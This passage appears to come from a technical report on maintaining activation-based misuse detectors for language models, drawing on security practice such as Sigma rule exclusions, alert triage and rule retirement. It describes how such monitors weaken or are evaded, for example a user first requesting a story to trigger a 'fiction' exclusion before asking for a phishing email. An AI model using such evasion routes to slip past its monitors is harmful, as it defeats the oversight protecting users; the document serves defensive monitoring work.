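The charity newsletter example can illustrate how a verdict gets back into the test suite. No published study follows an activation alert through this whole process, so the steps combine security practice with the testing methods described earlier.

1. **Alert.** Version 2.0.0 of the phishing rule fires on the newsletter, and the language model can't rule out phishing because the text asks readers for card details.
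2. **Verdict.** An analyst marks the newsletter as harmless and selects "predicate too broad" as the cause. A second analyst agrees.
3. **Search for similar cases.** An engineer reads 200 recent alerts with the same two elements and finds 40 genuine newsletters. If this had been the only one, closing the alert might have been enough.
4. **New examples.** The engineer writes several newsletters with invented charities and no personal details, and confirms that version 2.0.0 flags them. A rewrite that no longer triggers the rule can't test the fault.
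5. **Harmful partners.** For each newsletter, the engineer writes a phishing email with the same layout that impersonates a charity to steal card details. The new version has to keep catching these.
6. **Records.** Each newsletter and its partner go into the same split, with a provenance record that links them to the original alert.
7. **Change.** The engineer adds "pretend to be another organisation" to the predicate. The new element means retraining the detector, so the result is version 3.0.0.
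8. **Release.** Version 3.0.0 has to pass the new pairs and all the older tests, and then run silently beside the live rule.

The newsletters belong with the hard negatives because putting them in the benign reference set would raise the threshold. The engineer should also keep some pairs out of training so that the final test uses newsletters the detector hasn't seen.

Analysts' verdicts need some checking before they become labels. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that analysts who work for outside customers often pass on doubtful alarms to be safe, partly because missing something could lead to a fine. Other research they cite describes centres that judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Passing on doubtful alarms leads to harmless cases being labelled harmful, and quick dismissals lead to the reverse error.

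### Checking traffic the rule did not flag

Verdicts on alerts show how many alerts are true, but not how many harmful conversations the rule missed. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert records, four raised no useful network alert. Account owners noticed two of them, and other people or tools found the rest. In one of the four, an intruder used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The team wrote new rules to detect mining, and an alert later caught someone else mining from an internal account.

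A team can look for misses by reading a sample of the conversations that the rule cleared, but a purely random sample finds very few. In the cascade example, the probe cleared 919,805 conversations, of which five were harmful. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 98 per cent chance of containing none of them. If the team found none, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared conversations was harmful, which would still allow for up to about 900 harmful ones.

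The team can find misses more efficiently by reading extra conversations from groups where they are likely, such as conversations just below the threshold, those that a separate text monitor flagged, and those from accounts with confirmed misuse. It can still estimate the total number of misses if it records what fraction of each group it read. For example, if it reads a tenth of the conversations just below the threshold and finds two harmful ones, it estimates that the group contains 20. It should also read a small random sample of everything else, because an attack that the probe fails to recognise may score very low.

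Reading conversations that raised no alert is more intrusive than reading flagged ones, so the privacy policy has to allow it explicitly. A language model can screen a sample of these conversations first and pass only the doubtful cases to analysts, but the analysts will then miss whatever the model misses.

Analysts should receive the sampled conversations in the same queue as the alerts, without being told which is which, so that they don't assume the unflagged ones are harmless. The team can also add some known harmful examples to measure how often analysts miss a real case. This might also keep analysts in practice when real cases are rare.

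## Exclusions, ageing and retirement

The quickest fix for a recurring false positive is an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from firing under specified conditions. The rule then also misses any harmful activity that meets those conditions. As exclusions accumulate, a rule can become narrower for years without anyone deciding that it should.

### Nine years of exclusions in Sigma rules

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured this narrowing in SigmaHQ, using 8,234 changes to rules' logic between December 2016 and April 2026. The table shows one of these changes, to a rule that alerts when someone deletes or disables an important Windows scheduled task.

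| Part of the rule | Before | After 9 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A task deleted or disabled, with one of seven paths in its name, such as `\Windows\Windows Defender\` | Unchanged |
| Filter | None | `SubjectUserName` ends with `$` |
| Condition | `selection` | `selection and not filter` |

Defender, the Windows antivirus program, removes and re-adds its own tasks during upgrades, and each upgrade had set off the rule. The exclusion stopped those alerts by ignoring user names that end in a dollar sign, which belong to machine accounts. It also stopped alerts about intruders who disable Defender's tasks through a machine account.

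Sigma files have no field that marks such a change, so Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared each version of a rule with the one before. They counted three things in each version:

- E, the number of distinct predicates under a NOT
- V, the number of values listed inside those predicates
- S, the number of predicates that select what the rule looks for

A revision counts as adding an exclusion if S does not rise and either E rises, or E stays the same and V rises. The condition on S leaves out revisions that widen a rule and add a guard to make the new part usable.

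In the scheduled-task rule, E rose from 0 to 1. Another rule detects programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. A maintainer added `taskhostw.exe` to its existing list of three excluded programs, so V rose by one while E and the condition stayed the same. Such additions made up 31 per cent of all exclusions, and comparing only the rules' structure would have missed them.

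To validate the test, Dhananjeyan labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' commit messages. Of the 58 flagged revisions that were clear enough to judge, Dhananjeyan labelled 48 as real exclusions, a precision of 83 per cent. The test found an estimated 91 per cent of real exclusions, but most of the estimated misses are extrapolated from three cases among nine. Another 27 revisions were too unclear to label, and nobody else checked the labels. The commit messages provide some independent support, since words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 31 per cent of the messages matched to exclusions and in 3 per cent of those for other revisions.

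Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If every withdrawal was real but only 83 per cent of the additions were, the ratio would still be about 4.5 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

| Time since someone added the exclusion | Share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
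| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

These are Kaplan–Meier estimates, which allow for exclusions too recent to have a three-year record. Maintainers removed even some of these exclusions without reconsidering them. One rule, which detects programs that manipulate Windows backup copies, gained 27 exclusions over its history and lost three, but a maintainer had only replaced each of the three with a differently spelled version. The same rule excludes everything under `Program Files`, with a comment that users should replace that folder with the specific programs they run. That exclusion had not changed in three and a half years.

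The study doesn't report how long ordinary clauses last, so persistence alone doesn't show that maintainers neglect exclusions in particular. As a rough comparison, Long and Evans found in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* that revisions to the same Sigma rules added a predicate to an AND group about as often as they removed one. The imbalance therefore seems specific to exclusions, although those counts include housekeeping edits.

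Exclusions were about as likely to remain in force whether or not the rule was the collection's only cover for its ATT&CK technique. Of 71 exclusions on sole-cover rules, 63 were still in force (89 per cent), compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on other rules (86 per cent). Eight removals in the first group are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but nothing suggests that maintainers reviewed these riskiest exclusions first.

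Dhananjeyan and Kumaran offer an explanation that they have not tested. People review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. The timing of removals fits this explanation. About half came within six months and three-quarters within a year, while someone probably still remembered the exclusion.

One study examined how easily an intruder could satisfy each exclusion. An ordinary user could satisfy 64 per cent of the 5,336 excluded file names and paths by creating a program with the right name. Another 33 per cent would require permission to write to a protected folder. The study suggests starting a review with the 657 entries that are both broad and easy to satisfy.

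### Rules that never settle and rules nobody updates

Long and Evans traced 6,859 detection rules from Sigma and Splunk's collection, and found that about 56 per cent had their logic changed at least once. Among the rules that changed, 30 per cent in Sigma and 26 per cent in Splunk's collection alternated between catching more activity and cutting false positives. These shares are approximate because GPT-5 inferred the purpose of each change from the rule's text. In Sigma, 344 rules switched between these aims at least twice, and 58 per cent of those were still switching when the record ended.

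One Splunk rule detects when someone creates an account and adds it to the administrators' group. Its maintainers switched back and forth between a broad version, which reported an account if either event appeared, and a narrow one, which required both. Long and Evans suggest splitting such a rule into two, each with its own queue of alerts.

Their results are compatible with exclusions growing steadily, because a maintainer can widen a rule by adding a new selection and leave all the old exclusions in place.

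Outside active projects, rules may receive no updates at all. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) examined 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public repositories, all written in YARA, a format for rules that recognise malicious files. The median repository had gone 782 days without an update, but the sample included experimental and personal projects, so the figure is a poor guide to well-kept collections. Only about 94,400 of the rules were distinct, because people copy rules from one repository to another. A copied rule doesn't receive later corrections to the original, so a team that imports one needs to record where it came from.

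### How far public rules represent private teams

None of these repositories is a security team's live configuration. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, whereas a private team tunes its rules for its own network. A private team might add exclusions faster because its own analysts read the alerts, and might remove them sooner because it knows when a noisy program is no longer in use.

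Many private exclusions may also be absent from the rule file. Elastic, for example, lets users attach exceptions to a rule or put them in a shared list. Sigma has had separate filter files since August 2024, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's data may not include them. It is also impossible to tell from their study whether any exclusion was a mistake, because that depends on the network where the rule runs. The result applies most directly to teams that use SigmaHQ's rules unedited, since they inherit the exclusions.

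### Exclusions in activation rules

No published study has tracked exclusions in activation rules, so the comparison below is an inference from the Sigma results and from how the detectors work. An exclusion can take four forms, shown here for the phishing rule.

| Form | Example | Visible in the predicate? | What else it may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT clause | `AND NOT fiction` | Yes | A usable phishing email presented as part of a story |
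| Raised threshold | "Create content" goes from 0.82 to 0.88 | No | Any email the detector recognises only weakly |
| Added benign examples | Charity newsletters join the training data | No | Fraudulent appeals that resemble them |
| Narrower scope | The rule no longer runs on one company's account | No, if the setting is outside the rule | Misuse of that account |

Comparing predicates would reveal only the first form of exclusion. It would reveal nothing in Rozenfeld and colleagues' nine rules, because none of them uses NOT. A version manifest reveals more because it records thresholds and a hash of the training set. But a new hash could equally mean that someone added harmful examples, and the example manifest in the discussion of versions has no field for scope. The team should add a scope field and label every exclusion as one when making the change.

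Hidden forms of exclusion can also affect more than a Sigma exclusion does. Excluding `taskhostw.exe` affects one program, but raising the threshold for "create content" affects every conversation and every rule that shares the threshold.

A NOT clause is easy to exploit when the window covers the whole conversation. A user could first ask for a short story, which marks "fiction", and then request the phishing email. This resembles a Sigma exclusion that an intruder can satisfy by renaming a file. An exemption for a verified account is harder to exploit because an attacker would have to take over the account. A team could therefore follow Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's order of review, starting with exclusions that are broad and easy to satisfy.

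Exclusions that each hide only a few harmful cases can together greatly reduce detection. Suppose a rule catches 90 per cent of harmful cases, and each new exclusion makes it miss 2 per cent of those it still catches. Detection falls to 88 per cent after one exclusion, about 80 per cent after six and 60 per cent after 20. Every one of those changes would pass a regression test that blocks only a fall of 10 percentage points from the previous version, so the team should also compare each version with the first release.

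### Recording and retesting an exclusion

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date. Elastic's exception form has optional fields for a comment and an expiry date. For activation rules, a team could make both fields compulsory and add one for an owner. The invented record below covers a company that writes fake phishing emails to train its staff.

| Field | Example |
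|---|---|
| Owner | A named engineer on the phishing rule |
| Reason | Authorised staff training, with links to three alerts and the company's permission |
| Exact change | The phishing rule does not run on this account |
| Effect | Removes about 40 alerts a month |
| How someone could exploit it | By taking over the account |
| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if the contract ends or the model changes |

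Six months is a judgement, informed by the Sigma data, in which exclusions that had stayed in place that long were unlikely to be removed later. A reminder is therefore useful by then. Exclusions are also worth reviewing when the model is updated, because the new model's activations may no longer cause the false positive. Nobody has measured whether expiry dates reduce the number of outdated exclusions.

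Deleting an exclusion on its expiry date could flood analysts with the old false alarms. A safer procedure is to run the rule silently without the exclusion and look at the difference:

1. **Rebuild the rule without the exclusion.** For a NOT clause or a threshold, the team can recompute verdicts from saved element scores. For benign training examples, it has to retrain without them. Two training runs differ anyway, so it should train several detectors with the examples and several without. For a narrower scope, it has to run the rule on traffic the rule has not been reading, which the privacy policy must allow.
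2. **Score the stored harmful examples.** Any that only the version without the exclusion catches are cases the exclusion hides.
3. **Score recent traffic.** Analysts read the conversations that only the version without the exclusion flags.
4. **Decide.** If there are no extra alerts, the exclusion has no remaining purpose and the team can remove it. If they are all harmless, the owner can renew it for another fixed period. If some are harmful, the team needs a narrower exclusion or a better detector.

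Between reviews, the system can count the matches that a NOT clause suppresses without sending them to analysts. A jump from 40 a month to 400 would prompt a review, even though the rule raised no alerts.

Someone could also add an exclusion to hide misuse. Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a rule that alerts when anyone creates a suppression rule in Microsoft Azure, because attackers can abuse that feature and administrators can misconfigure it. A similar alert for activation rules should cover changes to the predicate, thresholds, training data and scope.

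### Telling a quiet rule from a broken one

A rule that never fires may have stopped working, or it may be working correctly on traffic that contains nothing harmful. When Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues ran YARA rules on sample files, they left rules with no matches out of their accuracy figures because those rules might target threats missing from the samples.

Small edits can stop a rule from detecting its target. Long and Evans describe a Splunk rule that should alert when one user creates an access key for another. One revision reversed the test, so the rule looked for users who created keys for themselves. A later revision accidentally inserted the word "change" into the query, so the rule matched only records containing that word. Maintainers soon corrected both errors.

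Even if nobody edits an activation rule, it can stop producing alerts after a model update or because the activations contain invalid numbers. Duan writes that a probe's loss of accuracy after an update is invisible unless someone measures the accuracy again.

A rule's normal alert volume gives some evidence of whether its silence means a fault. If a rule normally raises about 200 false alerts a day, a day with none almost certainly means a fault. But if a rule averages three alerts a month, and they arrive independently, about one month in 20 will have none by chance. Silence is therefore hardest to interpret for the most precise rules, because they raise few false alerts.

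The team can settle the question faster by regularly sending a known harmful example through the live system and checking that the expected alert appears. Security teams simulate attacks for the same purpose. No laboratory appears to have described doing this for activation rules, so the tests below are a suggestion. Each test starts at a different point, which helps engineers locate a fault.

| What the team sends | Where it enters | If this is the first test to fail, check |
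|---|---|---|
| Stored element scores | The rule engine | The predicate, thresholds and window |
| Stored activations | The detector | The detector's weights and input scaling |
| Stored text | The live model | The model, chat template, tokeniser and layer |
| A request from a test account | The public service | Routing, scope and delivery of the alert |

Several details affect whether these tests work:

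- A rule that reads replies needs a stored harmful reply. If the team sends only the harmful request, the model may refuse it, and the rule would be right not to fire.
- The set should cover every branch of the predicate, with some cases only slightly above the threshold. An obvious threat may still score 0.95 after an update that has pushed subtler ones below the threshold.
- Harmless partners are needed too, since a rule that fires on everything would catch every planted case.
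- The team should log every test, so that nobody later counts it as real misuse.

Rozenfeld and colleagues held out 50 misuse conversations per category to choose thresholds. These conversations could serve as planted cases to show that a rule still works, but using them to measure how much misuse the rule catches would give an overestimate, because the thresholds were fitted to them.

If the rule misses a planted case, something is broken. If it catches every planted case and raises no other alerts, the traffic probably contains nothing like them. It could still contain new forms of misuse, which the team can find only by sampling conversations that the rule did not flag.

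### When to retire a rule

A lack of alerts is a poor reason to retire a working rule, since the misuse it detects may be rare and serious. Isai, in *[Deprecation] AWS Elasticache Security Group Rules*, gives two better reasons for retiring a set of Elastic's rules: Amazon had withdrawn the networking platform they monitored, and another rule already covered the equivalent activity on its successor.

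For activation rules, four grounds seem reasonable. The first and third have direct parallels in Isai's case, and the other two are inferences.

| Ground | What to check first |
|---|---|
| The model is withdrawn | No server still runs it, including as a backup, and its successor has a tested rule |
| The rule fails repair | Retraining and other layers have failed, and a text monitor or another safeguard can take over |
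| Another rule covers it | The other rule catches the same harmful examples, including the rare kinds |
| It has no owner | Nobody will take it on, and it is not the only safeguard against a serious harm |

The third check must compare individual cases. Suppose the old rule catches 90 of 100 harmful examples, the new one catches 92, and both catch 85 of them. The new rule has the higher detection rate, but if the team retires the old one, it will miss five examples that the new one doesn't catch. Running both adds little overhead if they share a detector, so the team should weigh those five against the false alerts that only the old rule raises.

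A rule without an owner needs an expiry date, because nobody will renew its exclusions or repair it after an update. If the rule is the only safeguard against a serious harm, a manager should assign an owner before it expires.

Retiring a rule can also break others. Splunk's *Deprecated analytics in ESCU* warns that users' edited versions of a detection might stop working once Splunk removes the original. It points users to a dashboard of retired detections that are still switched on. Activation rules that share an element depend on the same detector, so the team should search every manifest for that element before deleting the detector. The team can also keep a retired rule running silently for a few weeks and read the alerts that only it would have raised.

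### What to keep

Elastic's *Deprecating rules* (2026) tells engineers to retire a released rule by marking it as deprecated, moving it to a separate folder, and adding the date and a short reason, instead of simply deleting it. Elastic also lists retired rules by name in *Deprecated prebuilt detection rules*, so an analyst who finds one in an old alert can look it up. For users who want to keep running a retired detection, Splunk's *Deprecated analytics from ESCU versions 5.2.0 and higher* recommends recording its history and the reason for keeping it, and backing up the lookup tables and query fragments it uses. Splunk adds that a retired detection may have no replacement.

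An activation rule depends on more files, so the archive should contain:

- the final manifest and the revision history, under an identifier that no other rule will reuse
- the definition of each element, with the training texts, labels and provenance records
- the exclusion records, because a replacement rule may meet the same harmless cases
- the test results, the date and reason for retirement, and the name of any replacement
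- the detector's weights, for as long as the team might restore the old model or have to explain an old alert

As with training data, the texts matter more than stored activations, and the team should replace any important user conversations before it has to delete them. It should also keep using the planted cases after the rule is retired, running them against its replacement or all the remaining rules to check whether a later change has reopened the gap the rule covered.

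## What carries over from signature and behavioural detection

Most of the advice on exclusions, versions and retirement comes from teams whose rules search logs. How much of it applies to activation rules depends on how similar the two kinds of rule are. An activation rule partly resembles a signature, which also has a named target, and a behavioural rule, which should also work whatever the exact wording. It also partly resembles other learned detectors, because it depends on its training data.

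### The named target

A signature's name closely describes its test. Anyone who reads the certutil rule can see what it matches and check an alert against the log record. An activation rule's name is only a label that someone gave to a set of training examples, so finding out whether the detector learned what the label describes takes an experiment. For example, Sadhu and colleagues' compliance vector scored just as well when they removed the rule it was supposed to apply.

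Signatures are also quick to write, and three of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed named this as a strength. A new GAVEL rule is as quick to write only when it uses existing elements.

Signatures can be less clear than they look, and three interviewees said they were too loosely written. One engineer described malware signatures that match only part of a program's activity, so the analyst can't tell which malware triggered the alert. An activation rule with a good token-level trace may be easier to investigate than such a signature.

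### Independence from exact wording

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a text pattern can become too narrow, using a rule for reverse shells, which are commands that make a computer connect out to an intruder and hand over control. An engineer notices that a real attack contains the characters `>&` and a similar harmless command doesn't, and changes the rule to require those characters. The false alarm disappears, but the rule now misses reverse shells written without `>&`.

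An activation rule can keep working when the wording changes. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a detector on English texts, and it also worked in Spanish and Mandarin. But the probes that Wang and colleagues tested relied heavily on phrasing, so a team has to test whether each rule depends on wording.

Behavioural rules have a firmer basis than probes for detecting unfamiliar variants of a threat. To run a scheduled task on another Windows machine, an intruder has to get Windows to schedule it, whichever program gives the command, and the machine can log that. No known constraint forces a model to represent every threat along the direction a probe has learned. The probe detects something that accompanied threats in its training examples, and a new kind of threat may lack it.

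### Dependence on training data

*Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in many fields but was rare in working intrusion detection systems. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, while researchers were using it to find attacks unlike any seen before. An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic treats everything else as suspicious, so it works only if its training data cover everything normal.

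They also described several practical difficulties. An analyst has to spend time investigating each false alarm, whereas a bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm. Normal network traffic varies enormously, and good test data are scarce. Even when a detector correctly reports something abnormal, the operator still doesn't know whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap.

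Their main objection has less force against activation rules, which are usually trained on examples of both harmful and harmless text. They thought machine learning suited that kind of task. Their advice to keep a detector's scope narrow also fits GAVEL, which favours targeting one concrete violation over "all phone scams". The practical difficulties remain, because harmless conversations are at least as varied as network traffic and most published tests use synthetic conversations. Named elements narrow the semantic gap if the names are accurate.

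Malware classifiers show how a learned detector can fail on unfamiliar harmless data. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale trained several on 184,103 Windows program files. One of them, MalConv, reads a file's raw bytes and had an AUROC above 0.9999 on familiar kinds of file. Its AUROC fell to 0.958 when Canale tested it on harmless programs built with software tools missing from the training data, and it caught no malware at any threshold that kept false positives to 1 per cent or less. A classifier that used features of the files' structure still caught 99.2 per cent of the malware, so the choice of input mattered as well as the choice of training examples.

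Another of these experiments, by Canale, closely parallels Shire and Kim's results on frozen probes. Canale trained a malware classifier on three months of files and tracked its performance for eleven more. Its AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files flagged 0.35 per cent in one month and 0.62 per cent in another. The files had changed while the classifier's inputs were otherwise the same. An activation rule can drift for the same reason, as well as after a model update.

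### The closest relative

The security detector most like an activation rule may be the one Momeni and colleagues run at Google. It has a named target, such as reverse shells, and works in two stages. A deliberately loose YARA rule selects any command that might match the target, and a small classifier scores the selected commands. The team sets the classifier's threshold to produce a chosen number of tickets a day and retrains the classifier on analysts' verdicts.

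| Stage, for reverse shells | Average daily volume |
|---|---|
| Raw log events | 250 billion |
| After the loose rule | 70,000 |
| After the classifier | 5 |
| Tickets after merging duplicates | 0.48 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the synthetic training data, 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands, in about 20 minutes. A classifier trained on these commands reached an F1 score of 0.95 on a test set from a year of real investigations. A classifier trained on examples that an expert had spent several days collecting scored 0.88 on the same test set. The expert's examples included only 70 malicious commands, so the small size of that training set may explain much of the gap.

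Retraining helped as well. On a year of distinct commands from Google's logs, a version retrained every day found 53 reverse shells and raised 30 false alarms, while a version trained once found 43 of them and raised 107 false alarms. Analysts see only the highest-scoring commands, so nobody knows how many reverse shells both versions missed. For the same reason, analysts' feedback can't correct a detector that gives a whole type of attack a low score.

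This design supports several practices proposed for activation rules, including synthetic examples, thresholds based on review capacity and a first stage that uses little compute. But Google's classifier reads the text of a command, so its inputs don't change when the company replaces a language model elsewhere. Security teams have less experience with rules whose inputs change with the model.

### How much security centres use machine learning

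Momeni and colleagues write that written rules are still the most common approach in security centres, citing a finding that only 10 per cent of centres used machine-learning tools for monitoring. The figure comes from a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which two of 20 analysts reported using such tools. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell how many centres the analysts came from, and they claimed no statistical significance. Eighteen of the 20 analysts used an intrusion detection system.

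More recent surveys give much higher figures. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of 444 security staff use AI or machine-learning tools, including chat assistants as well as detectors, but only 36 per cent have made them a defined part of the centre's work. *Chapter 3* of a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports that 67 per cent of respondents said they used supervised machine learning, which learns from selected examples, and 35 per cent said they used unsupervised learning. The lower figure for unsupervised learning fits Sommer and Paxson's argument, though respondents may not know which methods their products contain.

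Adoption doesn't mean the tools work well. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) summarises another SANS survey, in which 63 per cent of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response, up from 45 per cent in 2025.

None of these surveys measures what share of alerts comes from written rules. In Crowley's survey, 86 per cent of respondents act on alerts from endpoint security products and 78 per cent on automated alerts from central log systems, but either source can combine rules with learned detectors. Most centres plausibly still depend mainly on written rules, but the 10 per cent figure is poor evidence for this.

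### Eleven pipelines on one event stream

Canale also compared eleven families of detection pipeline on the same data, from signatures to language-model triage. The data came from a simulated company of 200 people and 343 devices, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. It produced about 415,000 events a day across 35 kinds of log. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Each pipeline had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began.

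The table gives averages over ten simulated runs. The third column is the share of attacks a pipeline finds before its false alarms exceed ten a day. Fusion means adding up weak signals about one person, machine or service. Graph fusion also passes part of each signal to linked people, machines or services.

| Pipeline | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day | Attacks found at its own setting | Events per second on one processor core |
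|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 0% | 73% | 1,070,000 |
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 0% | 69% | 540,000 |
| Correlation rules, tuned | 62 | 52% | 60% | 350,000 |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 7% | 56% | 473,000 |
| Outlier detection (Isolation Forest) | 270 | 3% | 36% | 44,000 |
| Unusual sequences of events | 14,000 | 4% | 58% | 85,000 |
| Fusion weighted by rarity | 30 | 49% | 62% | 238,000 |
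| The same, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% | 164,000 |
| Graph fusion, with tuned rules | 19 | 71% | 71% | 95,000 |

Tuning suppressed each rule for the accounts and machines on which that rule had fired during harmless activity. This cut false alarms from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell by only nine percentage points.

The way fusion combined signals mattered just as much. Each person or machine has a risk r, which rises with every new signal:

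new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the signal's score and f is the number of times a day its rule fires. Suppose two signals each score 0.6. If their rules fire once a day, each signal has a weight of about 0.55, and together they raise the risk from 0 to 0.79, above the alert threshold of 0.7. If their rules fire 90 times a day, each has a weight of 0.06 and the risk reaches only 0.12. With at most ten false alarms a day, this method found 49 per cent of attacks. The same formula with unweighted scores found 10 per cent, and adding the scores found 2 per cent.

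A team could combine several activation rules into a similar risk score for each user account, so that a noisy rule, such as one for "create content", would add little to it. Nobody has published a test of this.

Language-model triage removed most false alarms but also discarded real attacks. In one two-day run, Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day but closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that fusion had detected. A safer version sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let Gemini 4 close others only when its confidence was very high. Over three runs, this version found 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model discarded none of the 25 attacks it reviewed. On three new runs, it discarded four of 23. A team that uses a cascade for activation alerts should therefore count the harmful cases that the second stage removes, as well as the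 false alarms.

Running a detector cost less than $0.0003 per million events, while each call to a language model cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. Analysts' attention was the scarcer resource. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better pipelines found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62 to 32 per cent.

The written rules also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after finalising the rules. Tuned rules found 85 per cent of the earlier types and 22 per cent of the later ones, and tuned graph fusion fell from 97 to 30 per cent. Written rules therefore depend on known examples, as learned detectors do, because a rule's author works from the attacks that come to mind.

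These results have not been confirmed on a real company's logs. The simulation had about 35 attacks a day among 200 people, and its logs were unusually complete. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the pipelines found the testers' simulated intrusions only once within 100 false alarms a day. Those records came from a single source, so the pipelines had little to combine. None of the eleven pipelines read a language model's activations, but an activation rule that reads one model also relies on a single source. Its alerts may become more useful when a team combines them with account history and the results of a text monitor.

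### What teams can share

Security teams exchange the text of rules, along with notes on false positives, labels for the attack method and later corrections. Rozenfeld and colleagues want a similar exchange for activation rules, and cite Snort, YARA and OSSEC, three security tools with shared rule sets, as precedents. An activation rule takes the recipient more work than a Sigma rule, which a team can download, convert and run on the same day if its logs contain the right fields.

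| Part of the rule | Can another team use it? | What that team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate and element definitions | Yes | Check that they fit its own policy |
| Example texts and hard negatives | Yes | Run them through its own model and train a detector |
| Saved conversations with one model | Partly | Generate and label new replies if the rule concerns the model's own behaviour |
| Detector weights | Only on the same model, or after mapping the activations | Confirm the layer, template and number format, then test |
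| Threshold | Rarely | Set a new one on its own harmless traffic |

Published example sets need provenance records, because a contributor could slip in mislabelled texts, by accident or on purpose.

### What a coverage map can hide

ATT&CK gives security teams a common list of what to look for. It divides intruders' behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. A team labels each rule with the techniques it detects, then checks which techniques have no rule.

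Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found rules for 329 techniques in the Sigma collection. The median technique had three rules, but 84 had only one. If a technique's only rule breaks, or someone adds a broad exclusion to it, the map still shows the technique as covered.

The labels can be wrong, because nobody checks them against what a rule matches. One rule detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services but is labelled Application Window Discovery, a different technique. Of 3,110 rules, 348 name a tactic but no technique. The catalogue also changes, and in April 2026 SigmaHQ relabelled its rules for a new version of ATT&CK that had renamed one tactic and split another from it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore count coverage by technique number, which stays the same when tactics are renamed or split.

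Simulated attacks are a better test of coverage than labels. In Canale's experiment, every pipeline that kept to a realistic number of alerts missed data thefts that showed up only as unusually large reads or transfers in a single log. Canale then added a record of normal volumes for each account, table and hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 such cases. Canale designed this fix after seeing the pipelines miss these thefts, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new kinds of theft.

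A coverage map for activation rules should give the measured detection rate for each kind of misuse on each model version. It should also show which rules share elements, such as GAVEL's "create content", because a fault in a shared element can weaken every rule that uses it.

### Publishing rules or keeping them private

Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that sharing rules would save work and let newcomers start with tested ones. Regulators could also read a rule to see what a company's safeguard is supposed to detect. People disagree about what a model should refuse, and a public library would let each organisation choose rules and adapt them to its own policy.

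Rules can also be worth keeping secret, since anyone can read a public rule's exclusions and look for one that is easy to satisfy. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules on a live company network. Momeni and colleagues publish precision results for two of Google's detectors but call them "Detection X" and "Detection Y" and keep their targets secret.

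For activation rules, the disagreement over publishing predicates depends largely on Rozenfeld and colleagues' untested claim that avoiding a rule's elements weakens the scam. Publishing a predicate helps attackers little if the claim is true, but shows them what to avoid if it is false.

Until someone tests this, a reasonable compromise is to publish element definitions, starter example sets and predicates for common kinds of misuse. Exclusions, thresholds, planted cases and some test examples can stay private, because they help an attacker most directly and another team would have to replace most of them anyway.

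### Which practices transfer

The judgements below combine the published evidence with inference, since no study has followed a team using all these practices on activation rules.

| Security practice | Does it transfer? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifiers, peer review and version control | Unchanged | They don't depend on how the detector works |
| An owner, reason and expiry date for every exclusion | Unchanged | Activation rules need the same records, including for exclusions outside the predicate |
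| Separating false alarms from correct matches on legitimate activity | Unchanged | The two need different fixes |
| Setting the number of alerts by what analysts can review | Unchanged | Harmful cases are rare in both settings |
| Planting known cases to check that a rule still works | With changes | The cases must pass through the live model and include subtle examples |
| Testing a rule before release | With changes | Add tests for false cues, unfamiliar inputs and repeated training |
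| Learning from analysts' verdicts | With changes | Retraining one element can alter other rules |
| Sharing rules | With changes | Share texts and definitions; each team trains its own detector and sets its own thresholds |
| Mapping coverage | With changes | Record measured detection for each model version, and show shared elements |
| Rolling back to an earlier rule | With changes | The earlier model may have to come back too |
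| Judging what a rule detects from its text | Fails | The training examples and the model also determine what it detects |
| Running a downloaded rule after converting its syntax | Fails | The rule needs a detector trained on the recipient's model |
| Assuming that an unedited rule treats the same input the same way | Fails | A model update can change the result |
| Finding every exclusion in the history of the rule's text | Fails | Thresholds, training data and scope can hide exclusions |
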